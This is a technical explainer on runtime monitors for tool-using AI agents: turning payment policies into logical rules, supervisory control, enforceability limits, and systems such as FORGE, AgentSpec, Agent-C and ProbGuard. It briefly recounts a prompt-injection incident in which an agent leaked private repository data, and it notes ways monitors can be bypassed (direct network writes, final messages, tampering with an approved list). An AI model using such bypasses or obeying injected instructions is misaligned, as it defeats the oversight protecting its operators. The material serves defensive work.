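The assistant can enter C, where the balance is too low to cover wages, even if every payment is correct, authorised and the only one for its invoice. The danger comes from the total paid, so examining payments one at a time would not reveal it. Employees are also easy to forget because they never use the assistant. Once someone has thought of them, a simple rule can refuse any payment that would take the balance below the wages due. The state then has to include the balance and the wages.

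The procedure depends on the initial list of people, because if someone is left off, the hazards associated with them are missed too. Doshi and colleagues plan to measure how many risky interactions the procedure finds with real tools, but they have published no such results, so it is unclear how much better it works than an experienced engineer working without it.

### From a policy sentence to a formula

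Many companies already have written policies on payments, refunds and customer data, which a language model can translate into logical formulas. The model's prompt contains a sentence from the policy, the tools and facts that the formula may mention, and the format to use. The model returns a formula, and a parser checks that it follows the format and uses only permitted names. The parser does not check whether the formula matches the policy's intended meaning.

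Take the sentence "Never pay an invoice above €5,000 unless the treasurer has approved it." Here are two possible translations:

1. for every invoice i: pay(i) and amount(i) > 5,000 ⇒ approved(i)
2. for every invoice i: pay(i) and amount(i) > 5,000 ⇒ approved(j) for some invoice j

Both formulas are well formed, but only the first is right. The second permits a payment if any invoice has been approved. Suppose the treasurer approves an €8,000 invoice on Monday and an attacker sends one for €20,000 on Tuesday. Formula 1 blocks payment of the second invoice, but formula 2 permits it. A test with a single invoice would not reveal the mistake, because i and j would be the same. Even with a correct mathematical proof that the assistant never violates formula 2, the company would still lose €20,000.

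Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) call this false assurance in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a survey of 38 studies. They found that leading models write well-formed temporal logic formulas more than 90 percent of the time but often miss the intended meaning. They most stress a result from one benchmark, where only 24.8 to 34.2 percent of translations into a planning language were semantically correct. Taken alone, this result suggests that models get roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of safety rules wrong.

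### Where the 24.8 percent comes from

*Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark that tests how well models translate English into PDDL, a language in which one file describes the possible actions and another gives a starting state and a goal. The models received the actions file and an English description, and had to write the other file. The benchmark contains no safety rules. Its problems come from three toy worlds, in which robots stack blocks, carry balls between rooms or paint floor tiles.

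Zuo and colleagues compared each answer with a reference by turning both into graphs, adding the facts that each goal implied, and testing whether the graphs matched. An answer could therefore differ in wording and still count as correct. Of GPT-4o's answers, 96.1 percent were readable as PDDL and 94.4 percent described a problem that a planner could solve, but only 24.8 percent described the right problem. The survey's figure of 34.2 percent is for Gemma 2 27B, a smaller open model that had extra training on this task, which GPT-4o did not. The survey's range therefore comes from these two models, both from 2024. Zuo and colleagues also tested o1-mini and two smaller versions of Gemma 2.

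The score was also low partly because the models kept adding object types to two toy worlds that don't use them. They probably did so because many published versions of these worlds include types. Accuracy rose considerably when the researchers ignored this error.

Models did much better in a newer test. In *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026) tested six models from 2025, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, on 90 goals that employees of their planning company had written. The models were right in 92 to 96 percent of cases. However, this task was easier because the models didn't have to translate the starting state, and Balyo and colleagues had improved their prompt over several rounds of trials. The two results are therefore not comparable, and the gap between them does not measure two years of progress.

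Half of the 90 goals could not be expressed with the facts available, and the right answer was to say so. Each of the six models wrote a formula anyway for 2 to 4 of these 45 goals, which accounts for 18 of the 33 errors they made in total. This kind of error is especially dangerous in safety rules. If the state contains no record of approvals, a model that invents a substitute, such as "the supplier is known", gives the company a rule that looks like its policy but allows payments that nobody approved. An earlier version of the prompt produced many more such errors, and adding examples of why a goal might be inexpressible reduced them.

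Dantas and colleagues describe two other ways to reduce errors in meaning. NL2Spec asks the user about ambiguous requirements, and another method splits a long requirement into simpler parts. Neither eliminates these errors. According to the survey, no study of open-ended tasks reports an error rate below 10 percent.

### A specification for each instruction

A company's policy applies to every task, but a user's instruction can also contain limits, as with the shirt that the user wanted the agent to find and not to buy. VeriSafe Agent, a system from 2025 that Lee, Lee and colleagues describe in *Safeguarding Mobile GUI Agent via Logic-based Action Verification*, translates each instruction into rules before an agent operates apps on a phone. In their example, the user wants a table at restaurant R before 7 PM and wants the agent to do nothing if none is available. The translation has three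 rules:

- restaurant = R, date = today, time < 19:00, available = yes ⇒ *Reserve*
- *Reserve*, success = yes ⇒ *Done*
- restaurant = R, date = today, time < 19:00, available = no ⇒ *Done*

The app's developer defines the facts on the left, such as the restaurant's name and the chosen time, in about five to ten lines of code for each group of facts. GPT-4o then writes the rules. Ordinary software checks their format and types, so a comparison such as "name ≥ 100" causes an error. A second model translates the rules back into English without being given the original instruction as its task, and a third model compares this translation with the instruction. If the two differ, GPT-4o writes the rules again.

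Even this published example seems to contain the same kind of mistake as formula 2. If the agent tries 6 PM and finds no table, all the conditions of the third rule hold and the task counts as complete, even though a table may be free at 6:30. The user presumably meant that no table before 7 PM was available, but the rule is satisfied as soon as one time is unavailable. Translating the rules back into English might not expose the mistake, because "if the reservation is not available before 7 PM" fits both readings.

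Lee and colleagues tested VeriSafe Agent on 300 instructions for 18 apps. In half of the cases, the recorded actions fulfilled the instruction. In the other half, the researchers had changed a detail of the instruction so that the actions no longer fulfilled it. The system's verdict was right in 94.3 percent of cases, and in 98.3 percent when it had a stored list of facts that suited the instruction. On the 50 hardest instructions, the figures were 88 and 94 percent. These figures don't measure how often the system translated an instruction into the right rule, because a wrong rule can still give the right verdict on a particular run, as formula 2 does when there is only one invoice. The researchers also had to label the apps' screens by hand because they did not have the source code.

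The system runs its strict check only when the agent marks an action as critical. For other actions, it warns the agent and lets the action through if the agent repeats it. An accounts assistant would instead need a fixed list of critical tools that includes *pay* and *send email*.

Rules made from an instruction help define U, the set of states with an unauthorised payment. Because the translator works from the instruction and the developer's facts, a poisoned invoice that arrives later cannot change the rules. These rules cannot replace E and D, because a treasurer who writes "pay today's invoices" will not add that the assistant must keep bank details confidential.

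### Compiling a whole policy

*NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) presents a compiler that turns a company's policy document into rules for a monitor. The compiler splits the document into clauses, and a language model proposes rules for each clause in five runs. Ordinary software then repairs or rejects rules that could not work with the company's tools, and the compiler keeps the rules that a majority of the runs agree on. For an airline's policy, the model proposed 79 rules, many of them duplicates, and the compiler kept 10.

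The model can only write a rule by completing the phrase "block when …" with a condition from a fixed list, which people write in advance for each field of business. Each condition belongs to one of two types of rule. A *forbidden* rule blocks a tool while its condition holds, and a *precondition* blocks the tool until its condition holds. The types behave differently when a fact is missing. If the monitor has no record of whether the treasurer approved a payment, a precondition that requires approval blocks the payment, while a rule that forbids payments marked "rejected" lets it through. The compiler therefore prefers preconditions for anything that needs approval.

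For example, the clause "Basic economy flights cannot be modified" becomes a rule that forbids using the flight-change tool when the cabin is basic economy. According to Yu and colleagues, even this rule blocks more than the clause forbids.

Other mistakes were worse because they blocked actions the agent needed to take. A telecom company's policy told the agent to "always check that the bill is overdue before sending a payment request". The compiler produced a rule that blocked payment requests while a bill was overdue, which is the only time the agent should send one. The same condition was correct for the tool that reactivates a customer's line. In a shop's policy, a clause about identifying the customer first became a rule that blocked every tool until identification, including the two tools that identify customers. This would have stopped every conversation. The compiler's checks caught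 this error but not the inverted telecom rule, which was well formed.

Yu and colleagues cite a test of a system called AgentSpec, in which safety rules that a model wrote for agents in physical environments had a precision of 95.56 percent and a recall of 70.96 percent. The rules were usually right when they flagged a danger, but they missed almost three dangers in ten. These figures seem a better guide for people specifying dangerous states than those from Planetarium, though they also cover only one kind of agent.

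Some disagreements about a rule come from ambiguity in the policy rather than errors in translation. The airline's policy requires the customer's confirmation before the agent changes a booking, but it is unclear whether one "yes" can cover several changes that the agent announced together. The airline has to decide which reading is right, because a better translator cannot. Yu and colleagues counted violations by an agent without a monitor under both readings. They found that 66.3 percent of the agent's changes violated the policy if each change needed its own confirmation, and 36.8 percent did if one confirmation could cover several.

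### Reviewing the rules clause by clause

A person who knows the policy should therefore read each rule before it takes effect. NOMOS makes this easier by storing each rule with the policy sentence it came from. Yu and colleagues also describe FORGE, in which a model translates the policy into rules and people review them. FORGE also includes checks that the rules cover the source clauses and follow from them.

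Comparing a formula with its sentence is tiring, and a reviewer can easily overlook the difference between i and j in the example above. It is easier to judge a concrete case, such as "The treasurer has approved invoice 1. May the assistant pay invoice 2?" Yu and colleagues describe a system by Zwerdling and others that uses cases in a similar way. A model writes examples of permitted and forbidden behaviour, and the system rewrites its rules until they pass tests based on those examples. If one model writes both the rules and the examples, both may contain the same misreading of the sentence, so it is safer if the reviewer supplies the answers to the cases.

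The review also has to start from the policy and look for clauses that have no rule. Yu and colleagues found such gaps in the hand-written rules they used to count violations. They checked a sample of 160 actions with another language model and examined every disagreement. The rules had missed three violations in the shop's conversations: a refund to a card that the policy did not permit, and two exchanges of an item for the same item. Adding two rules raised the measured violation rate of the unprotected agent from 27.7 to 30.8 percent. For the agent that NOMOS monitored, the rate rose from 3.3 to 6.9 percent, because the compiler had missed both clauses too.

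### Learning from old runs and incidents

Recorded runs can reveal rules that are too strict. Yu and colleagues replayed old conversations and counted how often each rule would have refused a call in a successful run. The inverted telecom rule would have refused 47 of 49 payment requests, while the same condition on the tool that reactivates a line would have refused none of 44 calls. The method needs no language model, but it cannot detect missing rules, because a missing rule never refuses a call.

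Incidents can reveal dangerous states. Doshi and colleagues mention an agent on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, that followed injected instructions, read files from a private repository and published their contents in a public one. A rule against that sequence of calls would miss the same leak by email, so the specifier should forbid the result, which is that data from a private repository has reached someone who isn't allowed to read it. The specifier can then replay the incident to check that the rule would have stopped the agent before it published anything, and replay harmless runs to see which harmless actions it would also block.

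Sometimes no rule based on the facts a company already records would have helped, as with the bookkeeper's stolen mailbox. The company then has to record a new fact, such as the date of the supplier's last phone confirmation, before it can write a rule that blocks sending bank details when that confirmation is too old.

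## How does a runtime monitor keep an agent out of the forbidden set?

A runtime monitor applies the finished rules while the agent works. It sits between the model and the tools, and no call reaches a tool until the monitor has checked it. Each call goes through four steps:

1. **Intercept the call.** The program around the model hands the proposed call to the monitor instead of the tool.
2. **Compute the possible next states.** The monitor takes its record of the current state and works out what the call could change. For *pay* this is a simple addition. For a terminal command, the monitor may have to run the command in isolation first, as Tether does.
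3. **Allow or block.** If none of the possible next states is forbidden, the monitor passes the call to the tool. Otherwise it refuses the call and tells the model.
4. **Update the record.** The monitor notes that the call went out and, later, what the tool returned.

There can be several possible next states because the monitor often doesn't know the current one. After a timeout, the bank may or may not have paid, so *settlements* could be 0 or 1. The monitor can handle this by keeping the set B of all states that fit what it has seen so far:

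allow call c ⇔ Next(B, c) ∩ F = ∅

Here Next(B, c) is the set of states that c can lead to from any state in B. After the timeout, another payment without a key could lead to two settlements. The monitor therefore blocks it until the bank reports that the first payment has permanently failed, as in Liu and colleagues' retry rule.

The monitor also has to update its record at the right time. If the assistant proposes two payments for one invoice at the same moment, a monitor that updates its record only when results come back will check both calls against zero settlements and allow both. To prevent this, it has to decide on payments one at a time and record each as pending before releasing it. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) addresses a related delay in its monitor, FORGE. FORGE's record of events arrives as a stream, so it waits to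 decide on a call until the record includes everything that may have influenced that call. This wait alone might not catch a simultaneous payment by a second agent, because that payment may not have influenced the call.

### Three conditions for a reference monitor

In security engineering, a reference monitor is a component that checks every access. James Anderson set three conditions for one in a 1972 study for the US Air Force. It must run on every access, the programs it supervises must not be able to tamper with it, and it must be small enough for people to analyze and test completely.

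The first condition is that the monitor must check every route to the forbidden outcome. FORGE adds its checks where an agent program calls tools and makes web requests, so code that writes directly to a network connection bypasses them. When Palumbo and colleagues tested FORGE on AgentDojo, they had it check tool calls but not the agent's final message. A few attacks still succeeded after FORGE had blocked the attackers' tool calls, all through the final message. For the accounts assistant, a monitor on *send email* is not enough if the reference line of a payment can carry the same data.

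If the assistant can tamper with the list of approved addresses, it can get any email past a monitor that works perfectly. FORGE's guarantee therefore doesn't cover policies that let the agent change the policy itself or the monitor's process.

A language model that judges each call fails the third condition, since nobody can test how it responds to every possible text. A short program that compares *settlements* with 1 meets it easily. FORGE falls in between, because its guarantee depends on the code that intercepts calls, the code that tracks which event influenced which, and the existing rule engine Soufflé. A bug in any of them could let a forbidden call through.

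### When checking the next state is too late

A monitor can meet all three conditions and still let the assistant pay twice. Suppose the *pay* tool sends its requests through a client library, which resends a request by itself if no answer arrives in time. The monitor sees the tool call but not the resend. If the request carries no idempotency key, the payment can go through these states:

| State | Situation | Settlements | What can happen next without a tool call |
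|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The assistant has not sent a payment | 0 | nothing |
| 1 | The library has sent the request and is waiting | 0 | the bank pays (state 2) |
| 2 | The bank has paid, but no answer has arrived | 1 | the answer arrives (state 5) or the library resends (state 3) |
| 3 | A copy of the request is on its way | 1 | the bank pays again (state 4) |
| 4 | The bank has paid twice | 2 | nothing |
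| 5 | The answer has arrived and the library has stopped | 1 | nothing |

(The library could also resend before the bank pays for the first time. That would add states without changing the result.)

Only state 4 is in D. When the assistant calls *pay* in state 0, the next state is 1, which has no settlements, so a monitor that checks only the next state allows the call. The monitor cannot intervene after that, because every later step happens without a tool call.

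Peter Ramadge and Murray Wonham published a theory in 1987, called supervisory control, that covers this problem. It applies to systems such as production lines, where a supervisor can prevent some events but not others. For example, it can keep a machine from starting but not from breaking down. The supervisor therefore has to avoid a larger set than F, which we'll call W. It contains F and every state from which an unblockable event leads into W, and it is the smallest set with this property. To compute it, start with F and keep adding states:

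W₀ = F

Wₖ₊₁ = Wₖ ∪ { s : some event that the monitor cannot block leads from s into Wₖ }

The computation ends when a round adds nothing, which must happen eventually if there are finitely many states. For the keyless payment, it goes like this:

- W₀ = {4}, the double payment.
- W₁ = {3, 4}, because the bank can execute the copy.
- W₂ = {2, 3, 4}, because the library can resend.
- W₃ = {1, 2, 3, 4}, because the bank can execute the first request.

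The next round adds nothing. The only way out of state 0 is the *pay* call, which the monitor can block, and nothing leads from state 5 back into the set. The monitor's rule becomes:

allow call c ⇔ Next(B, c) ∩ W = ∅

The keyless payment leads to state 1, which is in W, so the monitor must block it before any money has moved.

This rule keeps the system out of F as long as the system starts outside W. Any state from which an unblockable event leads into W is itself in W by definition, so only a blockable call could take the system from outside W into W, and the monitor blocks every such call. The rule also blocks no more than necessary, because from any state in W some chain of unblockable events ends in F. Once the system is in W, the monitor can no longer guarantee that it will stay out of F.

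If the payment request carries an idempotency key, the bank recognizes the copy in state 3 and returns the stored confirmation, which leads to state 5. No unblockable event now leads to state 4, so W contains only state 4 and the monitor can allow the payment.

The company could instead change what the monitor can block. If the monitor sat below the client library, each resend would have to pass through it, and W would shrink to {3, 4}. Switching off automatic resends would have the same effect. But Li's experiments also included redelivery, in which the network delivers one request twice, and no monitor on the company's side can stop that. If redelivery is possible, state 1 is still in W, so the key is the better remedy.

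#### What W depends on

W doesn't depend on how likely an event is. In state 2 the answer will usually arrive without a double payment, but the state is still in W because one possible path leads to a double payment. If the bank doesn't accept keys and the network might redeliver, W contains the state after every payment call. The monitor would then refuse all payments, and the company would have to either go without them or accept some risk of D.

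A careless definition of F can have the same result. If *owed* in the condition for D meant the current debt, W would include every fully paid invoice, because the monitor can't block a supplier's credit note, which would lower the debt below the amount paid. The assistant could then never pay an invoice in full.

The computation also relies on a complete list of unblockable events. If the specifier doesn't know that the library resends requests, the model has no arrow from state 2 to state 3, and W contains only states 3 and 4. The monitor would then allow the keyless payment, and the account could be charged twice despite a correct proof that the modeled system never enters W.

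### Which rules a monitor can enforce

Blocking can't enforce every rule, even when the monitor controls every step. In 2000, Fred Schneider, who had defined safety and liveness properties with Alpern, described monitors as security automata. These are state machines that read each step of a program before it happens and halt the program if they have no transition for that step. Such a monitor can only enforce safety properties. Whether it halts a program depends only on the steps so far, so it can't halt one for failing to do something that the program may still do later.

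Jay Ligatti, Lujo Bauer and David Walker described a more powerful monitor, the edit automaton, in 2005. It can drop an action without stopping the program, insert an action of its own, or hold an action back and release it later. This lets it enforce some rules that are not safety properties.

Ray's rule is that every payment is eventually confirmed. An edit automaton can enforce this by holding back each payment until the confirmation comes, then releasing both. If no confirmation comes, the payment never goes out, so the rule still holds. This works if the assistant itself produces the confirmation, such as by sending the supplier a notice. If the bank issues the confirmation after it has paid, the automaton waits forever. While a payment is held, the model also has no result for its *pay* call.

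Ray studies a monitor without this power to delay, which he calls a gate. For each proposed call, the gate must decide at once whether to allow it, block it or substitute another call, and it can't take back a call that has gone out. The gate enforces a rule if it meets two requirements:

- **Soundness:** whatever calls the agent proposes, the ones that go through never break the rule.
- **Transparency:** if everything the agent proposes complies with the rule, the gate changes nothing.

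Without transparency, a gate that blocks everything would count as a success. Ray's Theorem 1 then states, for any rule P that at least one sequence of calls satisfies:

a gate can enforce P ⇔ P is a safety property and the gate's memory can recognize the good prefixes of P

A good prefix is an initial sequence of calls that can still be completed without breaking the rule. The right-to-left direction of the proof shows how to build the gate. The gate tracks the calls so far and blocks any call that would turn a good prefix into a bad one.

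For the other direction, suppose P is not a safety property. Then some sequence x breaks P even though all its beginnings are good prefixes. Up to and including each call, x matches the start of some other sequence that satisfies P. Transparency requires the gate to allow that call in the other sequence, so the gate must also allow it in x, where the preceding calls are the same. The gate therefore allows all of x, so it isn't sound.

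Under the confirmation rule, x is a payment followed by no confirmation. The gate has to allow the payment because a confirmation might follow, and if none does, it is too late to block the payment. Ray shows that having the gate decide at random or substitute another call doesn't solve this problem.

The theorem assumes exact predicates, meaning that the gate is always right, even on questions that in practice need a fallible judge, such as whether a text contains personal data.

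#### Deadlines

With a one-hour deadline, the confirmation rule becomes a safety property, so it might seem to follow from Theorem 1 that a gate can enforce it. But the theorem is about sequences of calls that the gate can refuse, and the gate can't refuse to let time pass. (Ray credits David Basin and colleagues with separating the actions a monitor can control from those it can only observe, in 2013.)

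W is correct here if the specifier includes the clock as an event the monitor cannot block. After a payment, the hour can always run out before the assistant confirms, so every state with an unconfirmed payment is in W. A monitor that can only block would therefore have to refuse all payments. The company could avoid this by building one tool that pays and sends the notice together, or by letting the monitor send the notice when the deadline approaches.

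### Checking the rules before using them

A company with dozens of rules may want to know whether a new one can ever block anything, since a rule that can't is probably a mistake. Ray proves that no algorithm can always answer this question if rules may use two counters that they can increase, decrease and test for zero. Two such counters can simulate any computer program, so one can write a rule that blocks something only if a given program halts. Determining whether that rule can ever block anything would mean answering the undecidable question in Franco and Gershenson's proof.

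The gate can still use the rules despite this result. At runtime, it only has to update its counters and check them, even if nobody can predict whether a rule will ever apply.

Ray also describes a class of rules for which an algorithm can answer the question. The counters in these rules never decrease. Each counter may belong to one key, such as a supplier, and rules may compare it only with a fixed number, not with another counter. The algorithm is in PSPACE, so the memory it needs grows at most polynomially with the size of the rules, though it may still take a very long time to run.

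Take a cap of €10,000 per supplier per day, counted in whole euros. The number of possible totals and suppliers is unlimited, but two simplifications make the analysis finite. The first is that all totals above the cap behave the same way, because a total never falls back below it. With C for the cap, the analysis can replace each total n by

min(n, C + 1)

so it needs only the values from 0 to 10,001. The second is that one supplier is enough. If some sequence of calls breaks the cap for supplier A, then deleting all payments to other suppliers leaves a sequence that still breaks it.

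The total has to return to zero at midnight, so Ray keys each counter by supplier and day. Each new day then starts a new counter, and no counter has to go down. The day must come from a trusted clock, because an assistant that supplied the date itself could start a new counter at any time.

The condition for D, *paid − refunded > owed*, falls outside this class because it compares running totals with each other. Ray notes that such comparisons can bring back the power that makes analysis impossible. The gate can still enforce D, but his algorithm doesn't cover it. Using pairs helps here too. The idempotency key for the accounts assistant came from an obligation and a number n that increases after a refund. "At most one payment for each pair (obligation, n)" is a cap of one on a counter that never goes down, so Ray's algorithm can analyze it. Trusted software must supply n, as it does the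 date, and a separate check must confirm that the amount is right.

### One rule in three systems

Three recent systems each have a notation for such rules. The examples below adapt each notation to the policy "Never pay an invoice above €5,000 unless the treasurer has approved it". In these examples, the assistant has a tool, *request approval*, that sends one invoice to the treasurer and returns the answer.

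#### AgentSpec: trigger, check, response

*AGENTSPEC* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a small language in which each rule names an event, the conditions to check when it occurs, and the response.

```
rule @large_payment
trigger pay
check
    invoice_above(5000)
    !treasurer_approved
enforce stop
end
```

The exclamation mark means "not". When the assistant is about to call *pay*, AgentSpec checks both conditions and stops the run if both hold. It could instead ask the user, carry out a fixed action, or have the model reconsider. The fixed action could be sending the payment notice, which a monitor that can't carry out actions itself can't do. Having the model reconsider gives no guarantee, because it may reach the wrong conclusion again.

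The rule is easy to read, but much of its meaning is in `treasurer_approved`, a Python function that someone has to write. This function must check that the treasurer approved this particular invoice. If it also accepted approval of a different invoice, a reviewer who read only the rule would not notice the mistake.

In one test, Wang and colleagues gave a programming agent 750 risky instructions, such as one to post sensitive files online. The agent tried to run 422 programs in response, and the rules flagged 333 of them, or 79 percent. Leaving out two categories in which the programs turned out not to contain the requested flaw raises this to 91 percent, in line with the paper's headline claim of over 90 percent. The researchers inspected the flagged programs and judged 58 of them, about one in six, to be harmless.

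In a second test, with an agent that handles household objects, the share of dangerous instructions it carried out fell to zero in all ten categories, from as much as 79 percent in one. The researchers based the programming agent's rules on the benchmark's own descriptions of the risks, so the first test provides little evidence of how well the rules would work against unfamiliar dangers.

The figures that Yu and colleagues cite for rules written by a language model also come from this paper, and they conflict. Wang and colleagues report 95.56 percent as both the precision and the share of risky cases that the rules stopped. That share is normally called recall, but they give recall as about 71 percent. The rules may therefore have missed either about 4 percent of the risky cases or about 29 percent.

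#### FORGE: rules over the record of who caused what

FORGE uses Datalog, a database query language. Each rule has a conclusion to the left of `:-` and the conditions for it to the right.

```
Approved(i) :- ToolResult(e, "request_approval", args),
               is_yes(e), i = argument(args, "invoice").

Deny(a) :- Actions(a), is_tool(a, "pay"),
           i = tool_arg(a, "invoice"), Owed(i, m), m > 5000,
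           not Approved(i).
```

The first rule records an approval for invoice i if the approval tool returned a yes for that invoice. The second blocks a payment if the company owes more than €5,000 on the invoice and no approval has been recorded for it. The words "approved by the treasurer" on an invoice have no effect, because only a result from the approval tool counts.

Datalog treats anything it can't derive as false. If an invoice is missing from the company's records, it has no `Owed` entry, so the second rule doesn't apply, and a system that allows payments by default would let the payment through. It is safer to have FORGE refuse by default and to write rules for `Allow` instead.

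What distinguishes FORGE is its record, a graph in which an arrow from one event to another means that the first may have influenced the second. Rules can follow these arrows over any number of steps:

```
HasSecret(e) :- SensitiveInput(e).
HasSecret(e) :- DependsOn(e, d), HasSecret(d).
```

An event carries a secret if it is sensitive input or depends on another event that carries one. These rules catch a supplier record that passes through three agents and five messages before it ends up in an email. However, FORGE treats each of the model's messages as depending on everything in the conversation the model received, so it can overestimate influence, just as a single label for the whole context can.

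In the test closest to the treasurer's rule, a group of agents queried US drug labels to judge whether a type of drug was linked to a health problem. Each agent needed a supervisor's approval before its first query, and an approval did not carry over to another agent or a later session. The agents made 40 unapproved queries in 15 runs when the rule was only in their instructions, and none when FORGE enforced it. FORGE blocked 40 queries, and the agents then asked for approval and tried again. All 15 final answers were correct both with and without FORGE.

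Palumbo and colleagues also ran GPT-4o on AgentDojo with a prompt defense that repeats the user's request after each batch of tool results. Adding FORGE, with rules about where each action and its arguments came from, reduced the attack success rate from 14.1 to 0.9 percent, but the agent completed fewer ordinary tasks. The benchmark counts some attempts that the monitor blocks as successes, and excluding those lowers the rate with FORGE to 0.2 percent.

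The checks take little time. With 32 agents running at once on a customer-service benchmark, the median decision took 0.72 milliseconds, measured from the agent's side.

#### Agent-C: checking while the model writes the call

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, whose rules state what must come before or after a call.

```
before(
  pay(invoice = i), state(amount(i)) > 5000,
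  f:request_approval(invoice = j),
  i == j && output(f) == "approved"
)
```

An invoice above €5,000 can be paid only after a request to approve that same invoice has returned "approved". A reviewer can see from the condition `i == j` that the approval has to match the invoice. The word `state` looks up a value in the company's records, so the rule doesn't rely on an amount that the model wrote.

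Before the model has finished its turn, Agent-C translates the rules and the calls so far into logic, and a program called Z3 checks whether they are compatible. If a completed call breaks a rule, Agent-C rewinds the text to just before the tool's name and has the model write something else. Rewinding requires access to the model's probabilities for each next word, which companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic don't fully provide. For their models, Agent-C discards the call and asks again. With a small open model, rewinding used up to 40 percent fewer input tokens (the chunks of text that a model processes) than asking again. If the model produces no permitted call within a set number of attempts, Agent-C records an error instead of making a call.

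The researchers tested Agent-C on 199 retail and airline tasks, including 34 in which the user tried to get the agent to break the rules. Agent-C raised the share of tasks that complied with the policy from 77.4 to 100 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7 to 100 percent for GPT-5. Since Agent-C enforces the same policies that define compliance here, this mainly confirms that the software works as designed.

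On three open models, average compliance was 38 percent without a monitor, 82 percent with AgentSpec and 100 percent with Agent-C. Kamath and colleagues attribute AgentSpec's lower score partly to its lack of rules about the tools' state. But AgentSpec's conditions are Python functions, which could presumably look up an order, so the gap may partly reflect how the researchers wrote the AgentSpec rules.

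Agent-C also accepts rules about the future, such as "after a payment, send the supplier a notice". It allows a call if at least one continuation would satisfy all the rules, so it allows the payment because a notice can still follow. If the model then tries to finish without sending one, Agent-C ends the run with an error, but the money has already gone. The researchers' proof that whole runs comply covers only runs that end normally. Ray's theorem leads us to expect this limit, because a monitor that has let the payment through can't make the model send the notice.

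The same test would let a payment without a key through, because at least one continuation avoids a double payment: the bank's answer arrives before the library resends. W is stricter and requires that no chain of unblockable events lead into F. Kamath and colleagues assume that no other process changes the tools' state, but a client library that resends payments on its own violates this assumption.

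AgentSpec and FORGE also check the rules as written, so with any of the three systems the specifier has to work out W beforehand and turn the result into a rule about calls. For the accounts assistant, that rule is short. In FORGE it could read:

```
Deny(a) :- Actions(a), is_tool(a, "pay"),
           i = tool_arg(a, "invoice"), k = tool_arg(a, "key"),
           not KeyFor(i, k).
```

`KeyFor` contains the key that the company's software computed for each invoice, so the rule blocks a payment with an empty key or one that the model made up.

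## What can be guaranteed when the monitor is uncertain?

The monitors described so far block any call that could lead into the forbidden set, however unlikely that is, which can mean refusing every payment. A company that wants its invoices paid has to accept some risk and needs to know how much.

The monitor can be uncertain about what a call will do or whether a condition holds now. When it releases a payment without an idempotency key, it has the current state but cannot determine whether the bank will pay once or twice. When it checks an email, it may be unable to determine whether the text reveals a supplier's price. Records of earlier payments help with the payment case because the ledger eventually shows how many times the bank paid. The email is harder because a person or a program has to read the text and judge whether it reveals the price.

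### Estimating risk from recorded runs

ProbGuard (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) learns from recorded runs how an agent moves between states. In the paper's household example, 184 recorded steps began with the stove off and the robot in the kitchen, and 31 of them ended with the stove on. ProbGuard therefore estimates the probability of that transition at 31/184, or about 17 percent. Repeating this for every state gives a Markov chain, a model in which the probability of each next state depends only on the current one.

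Counting alone would give a probability of zero to any step missing from the recordings. ProbGuard therefore adds one to the count of every step that the specifier considers possible:

P(s′ | s) = (n(s, s′) + 1) / (n(s) + m)

Here n(s, s′) is the number of recorded steps from s to s′, n(s) is the number of recorded steps from s to any state, and m is the number of possible next states. Suppose 98 payments without a key all went through once, and a double payment is the only other possible outcome. The estimated probability of a double payment is then (0 + 1)/(98 + 2), or 1 percent.

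While the agent runs, ProbGuard uses the chain to compute the probability that the run will stay out of the unsafe states. If this probability falls below a threshold θ, ProbGuard either stops the agent or adds a warning to the model's prompt. For example, if the robot plans to leave the kitchen with the stove on, the probability of staying safe might be 0.86. With θ at 0.9, the model gets a warning that includes the rule, the current state and the risky step.

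The researchers tested this on a simulated household agent running GPT-4o-mini, with 30 recorded runs per task.

| Intervention | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| none | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| stop, θ = 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| stop, θ = 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| stop, θ = 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| stop, θ = 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| warn, θ = 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

At the strictest setting, ProbGuard stopped the agent before it could finish in about 87 percent of runs, so those runs were neither unsafe nor successful. Warning the agent instead of stopping it let it complete far more of its work, but a model can ignore a warning.

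ProbGuard also monitored a simulated self-driving car in seven scenarios that ended in a collision or a traffic violation. It warned before every one, up to 38.66 seconds ahead with θ at 0.7. But at that setting it also raised an alarm in every safe scenario, so an alarm did not distinguish unsafe scenarios from safe ones. With θ at 0.3, it raised no false alarms and warned between 0.01 and 15.84 seconds ahead.

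Wang, Poskitt and colleagues also calculated how many runs they would need to estimate the probability to within 10 percentage points with 95 percent confidence. The household agent would need between 530 and about 100,000 runs, far more than the 30 they used. The car would need 185 to 1,016, but only under a weaker guarantee that treats steps missing from the recordings as impossible. The test results are therefore evidence that the monitor can be useful, but this guarantee doesn't cover them. Dantas and colleagues found no other study among their 38 that treated safety as a probability.

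The chain is also limited because it combines how the world responds with how this particular agent tends to act. If the company switches to another model, or an attacker sends a poisoned invoice, the agent's behaviour changes and the learned probabilities no longer apply.

### A bound that holds for any model

*Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (Baheri and Wei, 2026) avoids this problem by estimating only how the world responds to each call. It assumes the model will choose the worst call rather than predicting which one it will choose.

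Each state is a list of yes-or-no facts. The agent has a finite number of call types, including *halt*, which ends the run and hands control to a person. Unsafe states are absorbing, meaning a run that enters one can never leave. For each state s, the monitor permits only the calls in a list D(s), which always includes *halt*.

Let Vₖ(s) be the highest probability of reaching an unsafe state within k calls from s, over every possible way of choosing permitted calls. It follows from a recursion:

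V₀(s) = 1 if s is unsafe, and 0 otherwise

Vₖ(s) = max over a in D(s) of Σ P(s′ | s, a) · Vₖ₋₁(s′)

The sum runs over all next states s′. The value is 1 in an unsafe state and 0 after a halt. At each step, the recursion picks the permitted call with the highest chance of eventual harm. Baheri and Wei prove that no model can have a higher chance of causing harm than this, even if it remembers the whole conversation or chooses at random.

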